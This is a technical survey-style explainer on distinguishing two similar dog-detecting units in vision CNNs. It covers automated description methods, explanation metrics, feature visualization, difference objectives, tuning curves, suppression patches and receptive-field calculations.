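Captions may omit the details that distinguish two dog units, and a language model can't recover what they omit. For example, "a brown dog lying on a sofa" doesn't mention the ears. Showing the images directly to GPT-4V, a vision-language model of the time, worked better on the easy pairs but slightly worse on the hard ones. Dunlap and colleagues also tried subtracting the average embedding of one set of images from that of the other and turning the result into words. The top description from this method was right only 12% of the time on the hard pairs,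 though the method would be convenient to add to SemanticLens. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but they would still need to identify the detail that distinguishes the two units.

VisDiff describes whatever separates the sets, including confounds. If the dogs that unit A prefers also tend to have long coats, "long-haired dogs" may rank above "dogs with floppy ears". One application in the paper shows how to follow up a description. VisDiff found that people appeared more often in the ImageNet photographs that two classifiers got wrong. The researchers then used an object detector to separate photographs with people from those without, and measured accuracy on each group. The description was correct, but the effect was small, with ResNet-50 right on 67.2% of the photographs with people and 70.0% of those without.

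**Agents that run experiments.** A system that can make new images can go further than one that only describes existing ones. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, which uses GPT-4V to write and run short programs. MAIA can fetch the 15 ImageNet validation images that most activate a unit, generate an image from a description, edit an image and measure the unit's response. For example, it can add antelope horns to a horse to see whether they affect the response. To limit confirmation bias, it can also have a new copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

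Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 100 units in each of three vision models. A language model used each description of a unit to write prompts for images that should activate the unit and for unrelated images. Images based on MAIA's descriptions produced higher activations than those based on descriptions from MILAN, an older system that only looks at top-activating images. MAIA's images often did about as well as those based on human experts' descriptions. However, the researchers warn that MAIA needs human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples.

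In these tests, MAIA described one unit at a time, so they don't measure how well it would compare two. For a pair of dog detectors, it would be more useful to tell MAIA to find image edits that raise one unit's activation and lower the other's.

A single description may fail because the unit responds to several things. If unit A responds to floppy-eared dogs and to cars, one phrase for all its top images will either miss the cars or be too vague to help. SIEVE, the method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026), groups the images before naming them. It keeps a unit only if the 99th percentile of its activations is at least ten times the median, which removes units without a clear preference. It then crops the top 20 images, clusters the crops by appearance, and uses CLIP to choose the two best-matching phrases for each cluster from a fixed list. Finally, it uses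 an image generator to make pictures of each phrase and measures the activation rate, which is the share of pictures on which the unit exceeds the threshold for its top 1% of activations.

Comparing two dog detectors requires labels as detailed as those from SIEVE. For one unit in a ResNet-18, SIEVE proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so SIEVE kept only the coat. For a unit in another network, SIEVE gave "short dense coat", while other methods gave labels as coarse as "dog".

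On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's phrases had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that gap exists because SIEVE discards phrases with below-average rates and then averages the rest. Without the verification step, its average was 73%, still above the earlier method's. The rate fell to 75% for a network trained on satellite images, which look unlike the pictures the generator makes. A rate of 98% for "curly dense coat" on unit A doesn't show that the phrase distinguishes it from unit B until someone measures unit B on the same pictures.

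### How reliable the descriptions are

Whether a description seems accurate depends heavily on the test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit. The most common approach, which Zhou and colleagues used to check their labels, is to ask people whether the description fits the unit's top images. This measures recall, the share of strongly activating images that match the description. Recall doesn't fall when a description is too broad. In the paper's example, a unit responds only to pets, and "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet". Precision, the share of matching images that activate the unit, doesn't fall when a description is too narrow, so "dog" also gets a perfect score.

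Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two checks that any good score should pass. One randomly removes half of the images that match a correct description, which makes it too narrow. The other adds random images until twice as many match, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed because it never fell when the description became too broad. The researchers point out that passing is a minimum requirement, but correlation also did best when they tested the scores on units with known functions.

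The same problem is worse for a pair of dog detectors, because both units can pass with identical scores. Suppose there are six photographs: two floppy-eared dogs, two prick-eared dogs, a cat and a car. Unit A is active only on the floppy-eared dogs and unit B only on the prick-eared ones.

| Description | Recall for A | Recall for B | Intersection over union for A | Intersection over union for B |
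|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For unit A, intersection over union correctly ranks "floppy-eared dog" first, "dog" second and "animal" third. But if the vocabulary has no phrase for ears, "dog" scores highest for both units. However well that label fits, it doesn't distinguish them, and the scores don't show that the two units never respond to the same photograph.

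Choosing better negative examples prevents much of this. The pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes a description from up to five top-activating examples, then checks it on other strongly activating examples and on random negatives. Most random photographs contain no dog, so "dog" would pass this check for both unit A and unit B. If the negatives were photographs that activate the other unit, "dog" would fail. Random negatives also weaken the scores. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 top images and 25 random ones, it failed the check for overly broad descriptions.

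More recent pipelines make some use of the whole activation range. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the language model that writes the description receives captions of image patches with activation scores from 0 to 10, so its input covers weak responses as well as strong ones. But the captions can be very general. One describes a patch of grass as lush and vibrant, and wording like that would leave out a detail such as a dog's ears.

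**Testing on all images.** Asking people to label every image in a dataset is expensive, which is one reason researchers use only the top ones. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate the correlation between a description and a unit over all images more cheaply. They sample the most informative images more often, then give those images less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. This cut the number of images to label by a factor of about 30. The same method would work for comparing units A and B if dog photographs were sampled in proportion to how much the two units disagree on them, and each was weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection.

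The human raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters most for rare traits. If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a trait, the raters will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. To reduce such errors, the researchers combine several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the trait is.

In a comparison of methods on two vision models, linear explanations gave the best descriptions overall, ahead of MAIA and other methods that use language models. A linear explanation describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This form also makes it easy to compare two units. If both had the same weight on "dog" but opposite weights on "floppy ears", subtracting one explanation from the other would leave only the "floppy ears" term.

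**Sampling error and stability.** A description can also win by chance because the dataset is small or the list of candidates is long. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the description correctly predicts whether the unit is active. With $n$ independent images and $K$ candidate descriptions, the measured accuracy of every candidate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

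$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 5,900 dog photographs, 1,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, this is 0.03. The description with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 0.06 worse than the best candidate.

Other scores need more data. For intersection over union, $n$ is only the number of images on which the unit is active or the description applies. With 300 such images, the margin grows to 0.13. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the trait activates the unit more than a random image without it. For this score, $n$ is multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of images with the trait. For a trait in 1% of the dog photographs, the margin is 0.30, which is too wide to be useful, and fine distinctions between dogs often involve traits this rare. Accuracy had the smallest sampling error of the five scores compared in simulations, but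 it also failed both checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, so it can reward the wrong description despite its precision.

Yan and colleagues measure stability by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the images, rerunning the labelling method on each and counting how often each description ranks first. They then keep the most frequent descriptions until these cover at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using CLIP, gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic".

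Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set includes the right description, but the bound holds only if the right description is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a clear margin. If most floppy-eared dogs in the dataset have long coats, "floppy ears" and "long coat" may be too close for either to win by that margin. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent even though they all reuse the same photographs, so the probability is approximate.

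For units A and B, each resampling run should use the same photographs for both units and look for the description that best predicts A − B. Labelling the units separately could return "dog" for both in all 100 runs, a stable result that doesn't distinguish them. If "floppy ears" best predicts the difference in 60 runs and "long coat" in the other 40, the dataset can't separate the two explanations, and more photographs of the same kind may not either. Photographs of beagles and Samoyeds would help, as would images that change the ears but not the coat.

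## Designing images that separate the two units

A photograph of a dog's snout nearly always shows the rest of the head too, so we can't easily tell a snout detector from a head detector using photographs alone. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on reverse-engineering InceptionV1, Olah raises this problem for unit 409 in layer mixed4b (4b:409). The photographs that activate it most show dog heads, so it could be a dog head detector, a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector of a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah used an image made for the unit to answer the question.

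### Making an image for one unit

The technique is called feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe it for InceptionV1:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation, either at one position or over the whole map.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel.
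4. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat, for 2,560 steps in their case.

The result approximates

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ is its strength. Without some such restraint, called regularisation, the procedure usually produces fine, noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, scale and rotate the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. A third is to restrict the search with a model of natural images.

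Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5% and rotated it by up to 5 degrees, but didn't mirror it. Random mirroring would favour images that activate the unit whether or not they are mirrored, and could hide the difference between a detector for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing dog heads.

The optimised image for 4b:409 combined a snout, eyes and fur in the arrangement of a head, so Olah concluded that the unit is closer to a dog head detector. A photograph can include things that don't affect the unit, but the optimiser adds things because they raise its activation, which Olah and colleagues call a causal link. If 4b:409 responded only to snouts, adding eyes wouldn't have raised its activation.

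A single image can still be misleading. For example, the image for unit 143 in mixed4a seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the opposite way. The unit in fact responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated it most supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

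The reward they used compares which channels are active together in each image. For image $m$, let $G^{(m)}_{ij}$ be the sum over positions of channel $i$'s activation times channel $j$'s. The optimiser also maximises

$$C = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \cos\big(G^{(m)}, G^{(n)}\big)$$

where each $G$ is treated as one long list of numbers. This pressure can add unrelated details, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. Eyes in one of the varied images are therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to eyes. An image without eyes that activates the unit strongly is better evidence, because it shows that the unit doesn't need them.

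### Making an image for the difference

Separate images for units A and B will both contain whatever the units have in common, which may be most of a dog. It's more direct to optimise the difference:

$$x_{A>B} = \arg\max_x \big[z_A(x) - z_B(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the units' pre-activations, standardised over dog photographs as before. Swapping A and B gives the reverse image.

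This objective has a flaw, because $z_B$ can keep falling. The following scores are invented.

| Image | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $z_A - z_B$ | $z_A - \max(z_B, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy-eared dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wheel | −1 | −7 | 6 | −1 |

The wheel has the largest difference because it suppresses unit B, even though unit A hardly responds to it. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar difficulty with class probabilities, since the easiest way to make one class more probable is often to make the others less probable. In the last column, lowering $z_B$ below its average for dogs no longer raises the score, and the floppy-eared dog scores highest. Both versions are worth running because the wheel is a clue to what suppresses unit B.

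Where the units are measured also matters. If both respond to the same head but unit B's response peaks one position lower in its map, optimizing an objective defined at a single position can separate them just by moving the head. Taking the maximum over each unit's whole map prevents this.

Neuroscientists have worked on the same problem with real neurons. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, looked for stimuli that activate one group of neurons and suppress the others. They optimised the stimuli on a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict how each recorded neuron responds. With $\bar r_k(x)$ for the average response of group $k$ and $K$ for the number of groups, the objective for group $c$ is

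$$J_c(x) = \log \frac{\exp(\bar r_c(x)/\tau)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\bar r_k(x)/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 1.6, controls how heavily a strong response in another group counts against the stimulus. For two groups of one unit each, the formula simplifies to

$$J_A = \log 2 - \log\big(1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/\tau}\big)$$

This can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\tau$ at 1.6, increasing the difference from 0 to 3 adds 0.55, but increasing it from 3 to 6 adds only 0.12. The optimiser therefore gains little by separating the units further once they are well apart. But $J_A$ still depends only on the difference, so the wheel would score higher than the floppy-eared dog, and the limit on $z_B$ is still necessary.

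Burg and colleagues also rescaled each stimulus to a fixed overall strength after every step and kept its pixels within the range their projector could display. The same limits would stop an optimiser from separating units A and B through extreme contrast.

They used groups because earlier attempts to activate one neuron and suppress all others often failed. Neurons of the same type respond alike, so no stimulus activates only one of them. They didn't know the groups in advance, so they started with random ones and optimised a stimulus for each. They then moved every neuron to the group whose stimulus activated it most, and repeated both steps until no neuron moved. The method recovered functional groups in recordings from mouse and marmoset retinas and from the visual cortex of macaques.

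An optimiser would fail to find an image that separates a dog unit from a near-duplicate in its layer. Repeated failure to separate units A and B is therefore some evidence that they respond to the same pattern. It isn't proof, because the optimiser may have missed an image that separates them.

### Starting from different places

If unit A responds to several things, a single optimized image may show only one of them or a confusing mixture. In InceptionV1, for example, unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Restarting the optimization from different noise may not help much. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites an earlier finding that different random starts usually led to the same final image.

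"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" starts a separate optimisation from each of several averaged photographs. For a unit in a middle layer, the method takes the 1,000 ImageNet validation images that activate the unit most, clusters them by the activations they produce in the network, and averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. For the output unit for "grocery store", this gave separate images of produce, a cashier and a storefront.

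The disagreement images can provide the clusters for comparing units A and B. The 30 images per direction in the earlier example would yield only two averages of 15, so a real comparison would need more photographs or smaller clusters. The final image may also keep features of the starting photographs that affect neither unit. If a collar remains, for example, removing it and measuring both units again will show whether it affects either one.

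Both units need to be measured on every image, even one made for unit A alone. Some of the "grocery store" images that Nguyen and colleagues made activated the output for "custard apple" or "fig" more than the output for "grocery store". An image made for unit A could likewise activate unit B more than unit A.

### Whether to trust an optimised image

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network can be altered so that its feature visualizations are unrelated to how it processes photographs. In one demonstration, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that includes a classifier for distinguishing photographs from optimised images. The altered unit copies a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a donut unit when the input is an optimised image, so its feature visualization shows a donut. They used the same method to rearrange all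 the visualizations in the last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Two units with the same visualization can therefore respond quite differently to photographs.

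The researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1, since most networks have not been tampered with. They made a feature visualization for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs from that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. So in most layers, the activations from an image made for a cat output are no more similar to those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph are.

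That test covered output units, and dog detectors in the middle of the network might give a different result. The same comparison is possible for units A and B. An $x_{A>B}$ image should produce activations in earlier layers that resemble those from real photographs on which unit A is high and unit B is low. If it doesn't, the image may separate the units in a way that photographs never do.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that you can infer very little about a function's other values from where it reaches its maximum and minimum. For neural networks in general, knowing those two points doesn't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This worst-case result doesn't show that predictions from visualizations usually fail, and researchers normally look at photographs too. Still, two dog detectors that differ only in their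 moderate responses could have the same best image.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore rather than to confirm. If the image for A − B has floppy ears and the image for B − A has prick ears, then the idea that ear shape separates the two units is a hypothesis to test on other images.

### Sampling many images instead of optimising one

An optimised image shows a unit's extreme response, which may be untypical. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, sample a range of images instead. They start from the distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, and look for the closest distribution whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

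$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the activation and a larger $\beta$ shifts the samples further towards strong responses. Replacing $s(x)$ with the difference $z_A - z_B$ would adapt the method to a pair, though the researchers didn't test this.

Suppose the difference is 0 for 90% of images, 2 for 8% and 4 for 2%. With $\beta = 1$, these groups make up 35%, 23% and 42% of the samples. A cutoff at 3 would keep only the last group, while sampling also keeps some images with moderate differences. A small change in $\beta$ changes the proportions only slightly, whereas a small change in a cutoff can remove many images at once.

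The researchers' method, EnergyDPS, draws the samples with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the method adjusts the image in the direction that would increase the activation produced by the predicted finished image.

One test compared EnergyDPS with MACO, which optimises images, and DiffExplainer, which searches for text prompts, on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so they weren't single units. Images from all three methods reached similar activations. EnergyDPS averaged 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic score of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer. On a second automatic score, EnergyDPS scored only slightly higher than DiffExplainer, 6.78 to 6.75. In a small blinded study, four people and two AI models rated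 how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

These results show that the images are clearer, but not that people interpret them correctly. A clear image can also reintroduce a confound. If most floppy-eared dogs in the diffusion model's training data have long coats, its samples for A − B will tend to have long coats too, even if neither unit responds to coat length. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that affect the vision network. The method is also slower and needs more memory than optimising an image.

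### Rendered heads and tuning curves

Researchers can change one property at a time in computer-generated images of dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a 3D model of a dog head at different angles to test a unit that seems to respond to heads in any pose. Plotting the unit's response against the angle gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in visual neuroscience.

The standardised responses below are invented. At −90° the dog faces left, at 0° it faces the camera and at 90° it faces right.

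| Unit | −90° | −45° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Unit A responds to heads facing left, and unit B responds to profiles in either direction. Dogs that face left or towards the camera would hardly separate them. For a response $f(\theta)$ at angle $\theta$, the part that depends on direction is

$$o(\theta) = \frac{f(\theta) - f(-\theta)}{2}$$

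At 90° this is −1.35 for unit A and −0.05 for unit B.

The ears and coat can vary in the same way. Two ear shapes, two coats and nine angles give 36 images for each head model. Because every ear shape appears with every coat at every angle, the effect of the ears on a unit is the average change in its activation when the ears change. The design can also show whether the ears matter only when the dog faces the camera. Several head models are better than one, in case the result depends on a peculiarity of one model.

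A flat tuning curve is ambiguous, since the unit may ignore pose or may not respond to rendered dogs at all. At least some renders should activate the unit about as much as a typical dog photograph does. Mirroring photographs provides another check, because it reverses the dog's direction but leaves its breed, coat and surroundings the same.

The most detailed study of this kind is *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, by Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues. Some neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain respond similarly to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. To find out why a network would develop the same pattern, the researchers rendered 225 objects, 25 in each of nine categories that included faces, cars and animals. They showed each object in nine views from −90° to 90° to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet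 and recorded its activations.

For each object and layer, they calculated the dissimilarity $D_{j,k}$ between the activations for views $j$ and $k$, which is one minus their correlation. They then correlated these values with $D_{j,10-k}$, in which the mirror-image view replaces view $k$. This index is high if a layer distinguishes between views but not between a view and its mirror image.

For animals, faces, chairs, airplanes and tools, the index was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from the first fully connected layer on. Cars and boats scored high from the first layer because their fronts and backs are also roughly alike. Fruits and flowers scored low in every layer. An untrained AlexNet did not show the jump, so training was necessary. Several other convolutional networks also peaked in their fully connected or pooling layers.

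The index depended on the training labels. A network trained on photographs of digits, most of which are asymmetric, had a low index for faces. The researchers then mirrored half the digits and kept their labels, and the index became high. When they gave the mirrored digits separate labels, it was low again, although the images were the same. ImageNet's dog breeds are like the mirrored digits that kept their labels, since a beagle has the same label whichever way it faces. Training should therefore favour units late in the network that respond the same way to dogs facing left or right, while earlier dog detectors may still depend on direction.

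Pooling explains much of the jump. Suppose that mirroring the image, written $g$, simply mirrors a unit's activation map $f$. A pooled value $h$, such as the maximum, is then the same for both images:

$$h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))$$

The index describes a whole layer, so a low value doesn't rule out individual units that respond equally to both profiles. Checking whether A or B is such a unit requires a separate tuning curve for each.

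Farzmahdi and colleagues examined single units, choosing one with strong mirror symmetry for each of the 225 objects. The symmetry remained when they kept only a unit's most important pixels and disappeared when they greyed those pixels out. Shuffling patches of the important pixels mostly preserved it, which suggests that these units depended more on local features than on how those features were arranged.

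Shuffling would also be a good test of the original question about 4b:409. If it is a head detector, moving the eyes below the snout should reduce its response. A snout detector should respond as long as the snout stays intact, and a fur detector should hardly be affected.

### Testing for suppression

Tuning curves made from dog images won't reveal that wheels suppress unit A. An image optimised to maximise unit A won't either, because the optimiser leaves wheels out. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. This can happen when the unit has a negative weight on a detector of that concept and something else activates the unit.

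To find concepts that suppress a unit, the researchers looked for images that minimise its pre-activation, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. They tested each result by pasting it as a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of the 100 images that activated the unit most. They did this for every unit in the final layer before the classifier. The table gives the average activation.

| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
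|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches control for the effect of covering part of the image and adding sharp edges. Compared with them, the least activating patches reduced the average by 65% in VGG-19 and 81% in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues also tested labels such as "not water", which an earlier method assigns to units that are active outside the regions showing a concept. Patches of the negated concepts had almost no more effect than random ones, which suggests that a unit can fail to respond to something without being suppressed by it.

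In three examples from ResNet-50, units that supported one class were suppressed by patches from closely related classes. One responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by parts of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. The researchers say they saw this pattern repeatedly but didn't count how often it occurred. If it is common, two dog detectors could respond to the same breeds but differ in which other breeds suppress them.

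A test comparing units A and B should start with photographs that strongly activate both. In this invented example, both units have a standardised pre-activation of 2.0 before the patch is added.

| Patch | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wheel | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Cat face | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Compared with the random patch, the wheel lowers unit A's response by 1.4 and unit B's by only 0.1, while the cat face lowers unit A's by 0.1 and unit B's by 1.3. Different features suppress the two units, even though the units respond equally to the original dogs.

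The patch has to be close enough to the dog to affect the units' responses there, but it shouldn't cover the features that activate them. It's best to record the response at the dog's position, because a patch could lower an average over the whole map just by reducing activations in its own corner. Pasting several different wheels and cat faces in different places would make it less likely that the effect comes from one odd patch.

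## Comparing receptive fields

A unit's receptive field determines how close a patch has to be to affect the unit, but the term can refer to three regions. The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that can affect the unit at one position. Its size follows from the architecture, so it is the same for every unit in the same branch of a layer. The effective receptive field is the part of that region that affects the unit appreciably on average, and it also depends on the learned weights. The third region is the part the unit uses on one photograph, which might be a dog's ear in one photograph and a dog's snout in another.

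The terminology varies. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a neuron. Neuroscientists also use "receptive field" for the stimulus that a neuron responds to most, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) explain in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. A receptive field in that sense is closer to a feature visualization.

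### The region that can affect a unit

Let $r$ be the width of the theoretical field in pixels and $j$ the spacing, which is the distance in pixels between the field centres of neighbouring positions. Both are 1 for the image itself. A layer with kernel width $k$ and stride $s$ (the number of positions the kernel moves at each step) changes them to

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j_{\text{old}}, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = j_{\text{old}}\, s$$

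Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent rule that works backwards from the output to the image. If a network has parallel branches whose receptive fields share the same centres, the branch with the largest field sets the overall receptive field size.

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced InceptionV1, gives the kernel widths and strides below. For layers with parallel branches, the table uses the widest kernel.

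| Layer | Kernel width | Stride | Field $r$ | Spacing $j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 59 | 8 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 91 | 8 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 107 | 16 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 1 | 171 | 16 |

The next layer, mixed4b, has four branches that all read the output of mixed4a. At a spacing of 16 pixels, a 1×1 kernel adds nothing to the field, a 3×3 kernel adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, and a 5×5 kernel adds 4 × 16 = 64.

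| Branch of mixed4b | Channels | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 160 | 171 |
| 3×3 | 224 | 203 |
| 5×5 | 64 | 235 |
| 3×3 max pooling, then 1×1 | 64 | 203 |

If the network joins the branches in this order, the 5×5 branch has channels 384 to 447, counting from zero. It would include 4b:409, the unit that could have been a snout detector with a large receptive field. InceptionV1's input is 224 pixels wide, so a 5×5 unit near the middle of the grid can take input from the whole photograph. Calculating the size of the receptive field therefore can't show whether such a unit responds to a snout or a head.

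Comparing receptive fields is even less informative for later networks. Araujo and colleagues calculate final receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, both wider than a typical input image.

The theoretical receptive field is only an upper limit, because the widest path through the network sets it. A unit in the 1×1 branch of mixed4b has a theoretical field 171 pixels wide. If it drew only on paths through the 1×1 branches of mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, it would depend on a region 43 pixels wide.

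Still, checking which branches units A and B belong to can help. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4b and mixed4c, features that drew heavily on the 5×5 branch often responded to animals facing left or right, or to animals on one side of the picture. For one animal feature in mixed4c, 5×5 units contributed about 40% of the total weight, although they make up 64 of the layer's 512 channels. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full count, so membership of the 5×5 branch is only a hint that a dog unit depends on direction.

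### The region that affects it appreciably

Pixels near the centre of a field have more paths to the unit than pixels near the edge. In a stack of three layers with kernels of width 3 and stride 1, the seven pixels across the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure a pixel's influence by the gradient of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. They set the gradient to 1 at the central output position and 0 everywhere else, propagate it back to the image, and average over many inputs. For $n$ layers with equal weights, stride 1 and no nonlinearity, the influence approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

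$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

A 20-layer network with kernels of width 3 has a theoretical field of 41 pixels and an effective field with a $\sigma$ of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels and $\sigma$ is 7.3 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the theoretical field about four times as wide, but the effective field only twice as wide.

Real networks have unequal weights and nonlinearities, but Luo and colleagues found roughly the same growth in networks with random weights. Training can make the field much wider. In a ResNet they trained to label the parts of street scenes, the effective field in the top convolutional layer grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, compared with a theoretical field of 505. Two units in one branch start with random weights of the same kind, so a clear difference between their effective fields after training probably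 reflects what they learned.

Comparing units A and B requires computing gradients from one channel at a time. Many published maps instead combine all the channels in a layer. For example, *VisionHOPE* (2026) sums the positive activations of all channels at the four central positions, backpropagates from that sum, keeps only the positive gradients and averages them over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Keeping only positive gradients is also a poor choice for this comparison, because it discards the negative ones, which show where a higher pixel value would lower the response. A black nose may matter as much as a white patch of fur. Averaging the absolute values keeps both positive and negative gradients.

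The gradient map should be computed from the unit's pre-activation. When ReLU sets a unit to zero, the gradient of its activation is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank.

### Covering one part of the image at a time

A gradient may be a poor guide to what would happen if the dog's ear were missing, because that is a large change. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tested large changes by covering parts of the image:

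1. Take the images that activate the unit most.
2. Place an 11 by 11 pixel patch of random values on a copy of the image. Repeat every 3 pixels across and down, which produces about 5,000 copies.
3. Run each copy through the network and record how much the activation changes. The changes form a map of the image.
4. Shift each map so that the position where the unit was most active is at the centre, then average the maps.

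The table gives the theoretical and measured field widths for an AlexNet-type classifier trained on ImageNet. The ± values are presumably standard deviations across units.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

Every unit in pool5 has a theoretical field 195 pixels wide, but the average unit used a region little more than a third of that width. Within one standard deviation of the average, widths ranged from 49 to 92 pixels. People who looked at the top images for this layer's 256 units identified 15 units for dogs and several more for dog parts such as legs and bodies. The published averages don't give the widths for those units separately.

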